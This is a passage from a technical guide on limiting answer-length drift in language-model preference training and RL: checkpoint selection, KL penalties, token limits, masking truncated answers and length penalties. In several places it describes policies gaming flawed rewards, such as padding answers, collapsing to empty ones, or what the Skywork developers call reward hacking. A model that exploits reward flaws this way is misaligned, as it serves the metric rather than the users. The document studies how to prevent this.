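Suppose all eight answers in a group pass the formal check with $V_i = 1$, but only one addresses the user's question and scores above the threshold. With the formal check alone, all eight rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal. With the correction, the useful answer gets a reward of 2 and the others get 0.5. Their advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38, so training favours the useful answer.

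An answer that fails the check gets no credit for quality, so the policy can't make up for the failure with a higher reward-model score. However, an almost empty answer that complies can still earn more than a thoughtful one that doesn't. The threshold also limits the effect of the reward model's length bias, because an answer that scores far above it earns no more than one that scores just above it.

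The correction gave the best results on a Russian version of IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. But that benchmark tests formal compliance, so it can't show whether the empty answers had disappeared. Two chat benchmarks are more informative. After instruction-following training, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a Russian version of Arena-Hard and fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own benchmark. Neither change resembles the collapse that occurred with the formal check alone.

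### Signals that leave no lower limit on length

Checking the final answer to a maths problem usually gives more protection against overly short answers, because the policy loses reward if it leaves out reasoning it needs. This protection depends on the grader's accuracy, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* showed when answers collapsed to about one token.

A reward that always scores shorter answers higher does nothing to stop answers from shrinking until they are empty. If the reward for the four maths answers above were minus the number of tokens, both 100-token answers would have an advantage of +1 and both 400-token answers −1. Training would then reinforce the short wrong answer as much as the short correct one. The next group of answers would probably be shorter, and the shortest of them would again receive the highest reward.

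Preference pairs can carry a milder form of this signal. In one subset, for example, Lu and colleagues kept only pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one. The signal is milder because those short answers had been rated better than the long ones, whereas a rule that picked the shorter answer regardless of correctness would lack that connection to quality.

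## Stopping training early and limiting divergence from the starting model

If a training signal keeps pushing answer length in one direction, a developer can limit the change by stopping training early, without altering the reward, loss or data. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and has each one answer the same set of prompts held out from training. A judge compares these answers with the starting model's. The developer records each checkpoint's mean answer length and win rate, ends the run when several checkpoints in a row bring no improvement, and keeps the best one.

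Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, report that one epoch of training on an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about 30 minutes. At that speed, checking win rates every epoch, or even several times per epoch, seems practical, although they argue that developers cannot monitor win rates during training.

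Checkpoints need to be close together because a model can deteriorate quickly. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes a run that trained one model to imitate another, without preference data. The imitating model's score on a maths contest peaked at step 99. By step 155, more than 99% of its contest answers reached the 27,648-token limit, and repetition made up 56% of their tokens.

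However, an increase in length may be temporary. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, answers became much longer early in training and then gradually shorter. Performance tended to be weakest when answers were longest, so stopping at the first jump in length would have kept one of the worst checkpoints.

The candidate checkpoints should also include the starting model. In one setting in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), SimPO's win rate against the starting model peaked early at about 37% and then fell to between 5% and 20%, so even the best SimPO checkpoint was worse than the starting model.

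### Why the loss does not show when to stop

In DPO, the loss on held-out data and preference accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward) are both poor guides to the quality of the answers. Developers therefore can't rely on stopping when the held-out loss begins to rise, as they can in much of machine learning.

One reason is that the loss does not measure how much probability moves to answers outside the dataset (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good, one mediocre and one padded. The data contains a single pair, in which the good answer beat the mediocre one. The judge likes the padded answer least, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

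| | Good | Mediocre | Padded | DPO loss | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.668 | 54% |
| Later checkpoint | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.626 | 26% |

The later checkpoint has the lowest loss because it makes the good answer four times as likely as the mediocre one, but it also writes the padded answer three times out of four. Preference accuracy is 100% at both checkpoints, so neither loss nor accuracy shows the padding.

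Training on fresh pairs from the current policy would bring the padded answer into the data, but changes in the loss might still not match changes in the win rate. The loss measures how well the implicit reward predicts the judge's choices, while the win rate measures how often the judge prefers the policy's answers. Zhang and Ranganath construct cases where the DPO loss falls but the win rate does not rise and the policy does not move closer to the reference model. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

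Experiments support that advice. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared checkpoints from many runs and found little or no relationship between preference accuracy and win rate for DPO. With another loss, IPO, they found a weak positive relationship across models of different sizes, but not among models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate. In DPO runs by Barla and colleagues, checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, and stopping at the lowest held-out loss missed the best checkpoint.

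Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates at first rose as the probability of the chosen answers fell, and declined only after it had fallen further. A drop in this probability is therefore not a reliable reason to stop training.

The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning. Zhang and Ranganath found that lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate across many runs with KL-penalized objectives, but the model that supplied their preference labels also judged the results. If a reward model favours length and the final judge does not, the training reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

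### When win rates peak

Park and colleagues followed two DPO runs on the Anthropic dialogue data for two epochs, both with $\beta$ at 0.1. One used the ordinary loss and the other added their length term. At intermediate checkpoints they measured answer length, KL divergence from the starting model, and win rate with GPT-4 as judge.

Within the first 10% of an epoch, the ordinary run's answers nearly doubled in length and its win rate peaked. During the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence rose steadily, but the win rate did not improve. In the run with the length term, answers grew little if at all, the win rate rose throughout, and KL divergence increased slowly. At the end, this model had a higher win rate than the ordinary model, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and answers little more than half as long.

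A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its best raw win rate would therefore have ended up with a model whose answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, because stopping there would have prevented only the later growth. Keeping answers short would have required stopping within that first tenth of an epoch, before the policy had learned much else.

Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learned to write longer answers, which scored well with a judge biased towards length, and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. The length term may have removed that easy gain and left more to learn from the rest of the data. This explanation fits the measurements, but they come from a single pair of runs. The length term was also strong, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, ten times the largest value in their other dialogue experiments.

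Stopping early still matters when the loss includes a length term. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Where $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far from the starting model, win rates peaked after about 25% of an epoch and then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. Adding the length term to a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

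That result may be consistent with the dialogue experiment. In the dialogue run with the length term, the policy moved away from the starting model slowly, so it may not have gone far enough for its win rate to fall. Removing padding also leaves other ways to exploit a flawed training signal.

How soon the decline begins depends on the model and the loss, so a stopping point that worked in one setup is little help in another. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest model, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. The IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little further if the gap widens. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs, and the drop came much later than on the Reddit summaries. They trained only small add-on modules with roughly 1%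 of the parameters, which may have slowed the change.

As an alternative to finding the peak, Barla and colleagues train several copies of these modules on separate parts of the data, then combine them so that an answer becomes likely only if every copy gives it a reasonable probability. With two or three copies, the win rate levelled off instead of falling as it had with DPO. Their win rates do not appear to correct for length, so it is unclear whether the method also prevents drift.

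### Choosing between checkpoints

The rule for selecting a checkpoint affects how much length drift the final model keeps. The following example uses invented figures for three checkpoints, where the length ratio is a checkpoint's mean answer length divided by the starting model's.

| Checkpoint | Length ratio | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 58% | 57% |
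| B | 1.6 | 64% | 58% |
| C | 2.0 | 65% | 54% |

Each of the following rules is reasonable on its face, but they lead to different choices.

| Rule | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|
| The last one saved | C |
| Highest raw win rate | C |
| Highest length-controlled win rate | B |
| Shortest answers within 2 points of the highest length-controlled win rate | A |
| Highest length-controlled win rate with a length ratio of at most 1.3 | A |

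From A to B, the raw win rate rises by 6 points and the length-controlled rate by only 1, so most of the apparent gain came with extra length. From B to C, the raw rate rises by another point while the length-controlled rate falls by 4. Selecting by raw win rate would choose C, which doubles the length of the answers and has the lowest length-controlled rate.

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so B's 1-point lead over A is too small to justify answers a third longer. B could still be the better choice if users need the extra detail, which a developer could check by having people read both sets of answers.

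The highest of ten measured win rates is also probably somewhat above that checkpoint's true rate, because selecting the highest tends to pick a checkpoint whose score was raised by random error. Testing the selected checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer estimate.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), correcting for length probably changed the ranking of two models trained with DPO. One was trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4o, and the other on preferences from a simple rule based on model size. The first wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 and scored poorly there, which the paper attributes to the benchmark's length correction.

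### The KL penalty as gradual early stopping

Early stopping limits how far the policy can move by ending the run. A KL penalty limits the same movement by charging for it throughout the run. Let $D$ be the KL divergence from the starting model and $R(D)$ the highest average reward that the policy can reach at that distance. The penalized objective selects the distance that maximizes

$$R(D) - \beta D, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad R'(D) = \beta$$

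The policy keeps moving while a further unit of distance brings more than $\beta$ in reward. If the reward grows with the square root of the distance, $R(D) = c\sqrt{D}$, the policy settles at

$$D = \left(\frac{c}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Doubling $\beta$ then cuts the distance to a quarter, and tripling $\beta$, as Singhal and colleagues did in one PPO run, cuts it to a ninth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how the penalty affects quality. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting so many human judgments would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then ran PPO against a proxy and tracked the gold score as a measure of true quality.

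Across different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the run settle closer to the starting model, where its gold score matched that of an unpenalized run at the same distance. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

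If the two controls lead to the same trade-off, early stopping is more convenient because a single run provides checkpoints at different distances from the starting model, whereas each value of $\beta$ requires a separate run.

In DPO the equivalence is looser, because $\beta$ is part of the loss and nothing penalizes the policy's distance from the starting model during training. A higher $\beta$ leaves the policy closer to the starting model at the end of a run. But in the dialogue experiment, the ordinary run's KL divergence rose for two full epochs with $\beta$ unchanged, so a developer still has to decide when to stop.

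### Quality against distance

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described the gold score well in their PPO runs. It uses the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D}$:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they are unrelated to the length weight and the KL weight.) The gain rises with distance at first, but as $\log d$ grows, each further increase in $d$ adds less, and eventually the score falls.

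Setting the derivative $a - b - b\log d$ to zero gives the best distance and the gain there:

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The curve therefore also shows how quality changes over training. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, a run that stops at half the best number of steps gets 85% of the largest possible gain, while a run that continues to twice the best number keeps only 61%. Stopping somewhat too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late, and it avoids any drift that the extra steps would have caused.

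Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

The same formula fits direct preference optimization reasonably well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in $D$. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

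Neither study can identify how far from the starting model length becomes a problem. The gold model was trained on human preferences and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so both may reward some of the length drift that developers want to avoid. KL divergence also isn't comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-$n$ selection to reach similar scores.

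Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address a question that the 2022 work left open, namely how the best distance depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their analysis, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The constant $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a particular prompt.

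The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about any others. Even a perfect choice therefore cannot do better than the best of about $2pM$ relevant answers, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Selecting the best of $n$ moves the policy by a KL divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so the data cannot improve quality further once the divergence is much larger than $\log(pM)$.

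The best distance from the starting model should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It increases by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence with ten times as many comparisons, and by about 6.2 with 500 times as many.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy give little reason to prefer one logarithmic form over the other. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

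These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on distance comes mainly from the theory. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels. The logarithmic rule is a useful guide to how the limit should change with more data, but a developer still has to find the limit itself by testing checkpoints.

### Why a KL limit allows large changes in length

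Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and answer length. Models trained with a length term and a low $\beta$ had moved significantly further from the starting model than ordinary DPO models with matching answer lengths. A policy can evidently change a great deal without its answers getting longer.

The reverse is also true, because length is cheap to change. Halving a constant stopping probability from 1% to 0.5%, for example, doubles the average answer from 100 tokens to 200. The new policy continues 199 times on average before it stops, so the KL divergence is

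$$D = \log\frac{0.005}{0.01} + 199\,\log\frac{0.995}{0.99} \approx 0.31$$

A more realistic model might stop only at the end of a paragraph. If its chance of stopping there falls from 50% to 25%, the average answer grows from two paragraphs to four, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.52. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with little KL divergence.

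At a KL weight of 0.04, the first of these changes would reduce the reward by 0.012. Even a slight length bias in the reward model could easily outweigh that. A much tighter limit on divergence would prevent the doubling, but it would also prevent most useful learning. Under the bound from Aouad and colleagues, a policy limited to a KL divergence of 0.31 can gain at most about 0.8 standard deviations in true reward, while one with a limit of 8 can gain up to 4 if it has enough data. This is a good reason to combine the KL penalty with a separate length penalty, as Tsymboi and colleagues did.

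Some developers who train with automatic checks leave out the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) tested several small penalty weights in a variant of GRPO, found only marginal gains, and concluded that setting the weight to zero simplified the method with little loss in performance. Without the penalty, the token limit may be the only fixed restraint on length in such a run.

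## Token limits during training

Developers can limit answer length at three points. A generation limit caps the length of answers a policy samples during reinforcement learning, a data limit truncates stored preference pairs before training, and a deployment limit truncates the answers users receive.

| | Generation limit | Data limit | Deployment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it cuts | Answers the policy is writing | Stored chosen and rejected answers | Answers to users |
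| End-of-sequence token | Missing, because the policy never reached it | Usually lost along with the ending | Missing |
| Reward for a cut answer | Depends on the developer's rule | None, but the pair keeps its label | None |
| What the model learns | Often to finish sooner, depending on the rule | Nothing about how the cut answer ended | Nothing |

A deployment limit doesn't change the model, so an answer that needs more room simply stops. Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, describe a small medical model whose answers averaged 256 tokens, exactly the limit they report for it. Asked about a pregnant woman with painful bleeding, it was still weighing possible causes when it ran out of tokens, and it never gave a diagnosis. A version trained to stop sooner, through a term on the end-of-sequence token, gave the right diagnosis in 68 tokens. (The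 paper also mentions a 128-token limit, so its exact lengths need some caution.)

### What to do with an unfinished answer

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring answers cut off by the token limit. The simplest is to score them like any other answer. A maths check then gives a cut-off answer zero because it has no final result, even if the reasoning was sound. A reward model may still give it a high score, especially if the reward model favours length, in which case training reinforces the unfinished answer and makes the policy less likely to stop.

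A fixed penalty for responses with no ending prevents a cut-off response from outscoring a finished one. If the cut-off response scores 2.5 and the finished one scores 2, a penalty of 1 lowers the cut-off response to 1.5. The penalty matters less when the reward comes from checking a maths answer, because a cut-off response usually fails that check anyway.

The objection to both rules is that they penalize good reasoning for running long. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the token-averaged variant of GRPO, argues that this can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. It proposes either masking truncated answers, which leaves them out of the loss, or applying a penalty that starts before the limit and increases gradually.

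The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows what happens without either of them. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 40% of answers hit the limit at first. Since those answers earned nothing, the average reward on a prompt was

$$\text{average reward} = p \cdot a$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that finish and $a$ is the accuracy of those that do. Raising $p$ from 60% to 80% while $a$ falls from 70% to 60% would still raise the average from 0.42 to 0.48.

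For about 100 steps of training, the share of truncated answers fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among finished answers dropped. This drop does not necessarily mean the model became worse at maths, because the answers that used to hit the limit probably came from harder problems and now counted towards that accuracy.

### Masking truncated answers

Masking gives truncated answers an advantage of zero, so they don't directly change the policy. The developer still has to decide whether to count those answers' rewards in the group's average. The table shows the advantages for a group of four answers under each rule.

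| Answer | Reward | No masking | Masked, reward still counts | Masked, reward excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Finished, correct | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Finished, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Truncated | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the truncated answer's reward still counts, the finished answers have a combined advantage of +1, so training still favours finishing. Excluding that reward makes their advantages add up to zero, which removes the incentive. If a group has one correct, finished answer and three truncated ones, excluding the truncated rewards leaves nothing to compare the correct answer with, so the policy learns nothing from it.

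The Skywork developers tested all three rules. When they excluded the rewards of truncated answers, accuracy among finished answers rose, but the truncated share climbed and overall training accuracy fell, which they considered a form of reward hacking. Masking truncated answers while still counting their rewards gave results between those of the other two rules. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens at test time, all three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the model trained without masking used fewer tokens. The developers did not use masking in their final training run.

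Other teams found masking more useful. In *DAPO*, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward as the token limit rose in four stages. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially too long. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had almost disappeared by 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on two maths and two coding benchmarks.

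*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with 8-billion-parameter models and offers a plausible explanation. A limit of 8,000 tokens cuts off many answers in the middle of sound reasoning, and penalizing those answers is unfair. At 20,000 tokens, more of the truncated answers are repetitive and would never have finished, so penalizing them is useful. Whether masking helps therefore depends on which kind of truncated answer is more common.

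The same paper found that, without masking, repetitive answers made up a growing share of the truncated answers in an instruction-tuned model. With masking, that share fell and stayed low. The paper concludes that masking helps the model learn when to stop, but the evidence doesn't fully establish this. A penalty could also remove the coherent long answers first, which would raise the repetitive share even if the number of repetitive answers stayed the same. Reporting repetition as a share of all answers would help separate the two explanations.

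Masking also leaves each update with fewer answers to learn from. The Skywork developers suggest this may be why excluding the truncated rewards brought no gain in accuracy at 32,000 tokens. A more selective rule may waste less data. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a coding run that masked a truncated answer only if it met further conditions, such as not being repetitive. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than with full masking or no masking.

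Two current training libraries, TRL (documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*) and EasyDeL, offer masking but leave it off by default. EasyDeL describes its option as dropping unfinished answers from the loss. The rewards for those answers presumably still count towards the group average, which would preserve some incentive to finish.

### DAPO's gradual penalty

A gradual penalty avoids a sudden loss of reward at the limit. With $L$ for the limit and $B$ for the size of a buffer just below it, *DAPO* adds this term to the reward for correctness:

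$$R_{len}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - B \\ \dfrac{(L - B) - |y|}{B} & L - B < |y| \le L \\ -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

If the limit is 1,000 tokens and the buffer is 200, the penalty starts at 800. An answer of 750 tokens gets 0, one of 900 gets −0.5, and one of 1,100 gets −1. If generation stops at 1,000 tokens, a truncated answer gets −1 because it uses the whole buffer.

*DAPO* gives a correctness reward of +1 or −1, so a correct answer of 900 tokens receives 0.5 in total. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit receives 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The length term therefore can't give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a correct one that ends within the limit.

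GRPO's normalization can undo the penalty's gradual effect when the other rewards are equal. If four answers are correct, three with 700 tokens and a fourth with 810, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. The fourth answer's advantage is −1.73, the same as it would be at 900 tokens. *DAPO* avoids this case by discarding groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. A developer who copies the penalty without that filter could punish small overruns heavily.

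*DAPO* used a limit of 20,480 tokens with a 4,096-token buffer, so the penalty began at 16,384. Adding the penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41. The model already had masking and a looser limit on how much each update could raise token probabilities, so the 3-point gain is the penalty's effect on top of those changes, not on plain GRPO. The gain is also modest, since *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* estimates a standard deviation of 1.2 points for its own AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 runs.

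### Answers that gather below the limit

A limit keeps answers from growing past a certain point but doesn't remove the reason they were growing. If a reward model adds 0.001 for each extra token, a policy penalized for unfinished answers still gets more reward by writing almost up to the limit. In the 1,000-token example, the gradual penalty subtracts 0.005 per token inside the buffer, so reward peaks at 800 tokens and answers would cluster there instead of near 1,000. Removing the incentive below that point requires changing the reward itself.

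Masking can make this worse because it removes the penalty for exceeding the token limit. In the coding runs in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masking more of the truncated answers made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them made length grow about as fast as masking all of them.

The mean length can hide this drift. If 10% of answers hit a 1,000-token limit and the rest average 800 tokens, the overall mean is 820. If 40% hit the limit later in training and the rest average 700, the mean is still 820, even though four times as many answers are unfinished. The average for finished answers can fall because the longest of them have grown past the limit and are no longer included in it.

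Omitting long answers from the batch is also unreliable, since it worked on only one of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets.

### What a fixed limit costs on maths problems

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared two fixed token limits with standard GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. MATH500 is a set of mostly easier problems.

| | AIME 2024 score | Mean tokens on AIME | MATH500 score | Mean tokens on MATH500 |
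|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| 8,000-token limit | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

The models could write up to 32,768 tokens in the tests, so the shorter answers from those trained under a limit were learned. On AIME, the 4,000-token limit made answers about a quarter as long as those from standard GRPO but eliminated most of the gain from training. On MATH500, the 8,000-token limit halved the length without reducing accuracy.

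Li, Lou and colleagues argue that a single limit suppresses reasoning that hard problems need. The two benchmarks support this. Raising the limit would only partly solve the problem, because a limit high enough for AIME would do little to shorten answers on MATH500. Li, Lou and colleagues instead propose scaling each reward by the answer's length relative to its group's average.

A tight limit may do less harm if it is temporary. The Skywork developers trained one model at 8,000 tokens for 540 steps and then at 16,000, and another at 16,000 throughout. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a first stage at 8,000 tokens lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. Training at 16,000 tokens then raised it to 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a model that skipped the first stage. Extending the first stage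 from 1,200 to 2,300 steps brought no further benefit after the move to 16,000.

All these results concern mathematical reasoning, where cutting an answer short can remove the final result. A chat answer often remains partly useful without its last paragraph, and its extra length is more likely to be padding. The AIME scores are therefore poor evidence of how much a limit would reduce answer quality in chat training.

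### Cutting stored preference pairs

In DPO, limiting the token length of stored pairs saves memory, but it can remove the end of an answer, which shows the model when to stop. TRL cuts from the end by default. With a limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together, a 300-token prompt leaves 724 tokens for the answer. A 900-token chosen answer then loses its last 176 tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, while a 500-token rejected answer stays whole.

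When the token limit cuts off the chosen answer but not the rejected one, the chosen answer loses its end-of-sequence token. Training on this pair lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected answer stopped, but can't raise the probability of stopping where the chosen answer did. The pair therefore pushes the policy towards longer answers, even though the cut has made the chosen answer shorter. If the rejected answer were the longer one and were cut off instead, the pair would favour stopping. The first case is probably more common, because chosen answers are usually longer.

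The order in which the code shortens an answer and adds the end-of-sequence token also matters. An older version of EasyDeL adds this token to every stored answer and can also limit the answer's length. If the code adds the token before cutting, long answers lose it. Cutting first would be worse, because the token would then follow an unfinished answer, and the model could learn to stop mid-sentence.

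Cutting from the start, the default in EasyDeL's DPO trainer, keeps the ending but may remove part of the question. The user jdebaer reported in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs* that TRL 0.16.0 padded the answers in a batch to equal length before cutting them. Cutting from the start could then leave only padding from a very short answer, so that answer contributed nothing to the loss. Hugging Face now tells developers in its *DPO Trainer* documentation to cut before padding if they write their own batching code.

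The safest approach is to set the token limit above the length of nearly all the pairs and remove the few that don't fit. However, this removes the longest answers, which can change which lengths the data favours. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers before and after the removal would show whether this has happened.

### Choosing a limit and what to log

The right generation limit depends on the model and the task. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on grade-school maths. They found that the best answer length was consistently below 200 tokens, so they set the limit at 200. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe for a long-reasoning model that sets the limit at 32,768 tokens.

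A practical way to choose a token limit is to have the starting model answer a few hundred training prompts under a generous limit, then measure the lengths of its good answers. If 95% of them are under 900 tokens and 99% are under 1,300, a limit of 900 would cut off one good answer in twenty from the start of training. With a limit of 1,600 and a 300-token buffer, the gradual penalty would start at 1,300 and affect almost none of them. The estimate should exclude repetitive answers, because they will reach any limit.

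When questions are chosen to fit a token limit, the answer lengths need to be measured on the model being trained. For its 8,000-token stage, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used fairly simple questions that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 mostly answered in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, but about 30% of the answers from the model being trained were still too long at first.

The most important figure to log is the share of answers that hit the limit. TRL's GRPO trainer records it, along with the mean length of all answers, the mean length of those that finished, and the share of answers in groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. Developers should also log accuracy among finished answers and the share of all answers that are both truncated and repetitive. If the truncated share rises and most of those answers were still making progress when cut off, the limit is probably too low. If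 most are repetitive, raising the limit would only produce more repetition.

TRL's DPO trainer doesn't log the length of the policy's answers or the share of dataset answers it truncates. A developer can count the truncated answers once before training, separately for chosen and rejected answers, and measure the length of the policy's answers at each checkpoint. The token limit for generating those checkpoint answers needs to be well above the expected length, or truncation will hide any growth in length.

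## Length penalties in the reward

A token limit affects only answers that come close to it. A length penalty reduces the reward as answers get longer, even far below the limit, so it can offset the incentive that makes answers grow. It also lets the policy raise its reward by writing less.

Length penalties differ in which answers they apply to and how large they are. In the table, $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\bar\ell$ is the group's mean length, $L$ is a target length, and $p$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the penalty's strength, $f$ is any function that increases with length, and $\mathbf{1}_{correct}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

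| Family | Reward after the penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $R - \lambda\ell$ | Every token costs the same in every answer |
| Target length | $R - \lambda\lvert \ell - L\rvert$ | Answers pay for being too long or too short |
| Correct answers only | $R - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{correct}\,f(\ell)$ | Wrong answers pay nothing |
| Scaled to difficulty | $R - \lambda\,p\,\ell$ | Tokens cost more on easy prompts |
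| Multiplicative | $R\,/\,(1 + \alpha\ell/\bar\ell)$ | Tokens cost more in answers with a high reward |

Many methods combine two or more of these. DAPO's penalty near the token limit is an additive one that starts late.

### Subtracting and dividing

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt. The last two columns show the rewards after subtracting 0.001 points per token, and after dividing by $1 + 0.33\,\ell/\bar\ell$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length, 475 tokens.

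| Answer | Length | Reward | After subtraction | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| B | 500 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| C | 400 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.23 |
| D | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

After subtraction, the worst answer, D, scores higher than the best, A. GRPO would give D an advantage of +0.17 and A one of −0.51, so training would make D more likely and A less likely. After division, A and B have advantages of +0.88 and +1.10, while C and D have −0.86 and −1.12. Length still puts B above A, but the two are close in quality.

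Subtraction is also harsher in this example, lowering A's reward by 0.9 points where division lowers it by only 0.35. With a quarter of the per-token penalty, subtraction would keep A and B well ahead of C and D. But if all four rewards are zero, subtraction leaves differences that come only from length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales them up, so the 100-token answer gets an advantage of +1.31 however small $\lambda$ is. The multiplicative penalty gives no such signal, because dividing a reward of zero leaves it at zero.

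An additive length penalty can fail by raising the average reward while accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. Within 50 steps, its mean answer length on grade-school maths problems fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 points and the drop in accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

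Li, Lou and colleagues found that additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. A group-based additive penalty taken from another model, Kimi k1.5, made training collapse in their setup.

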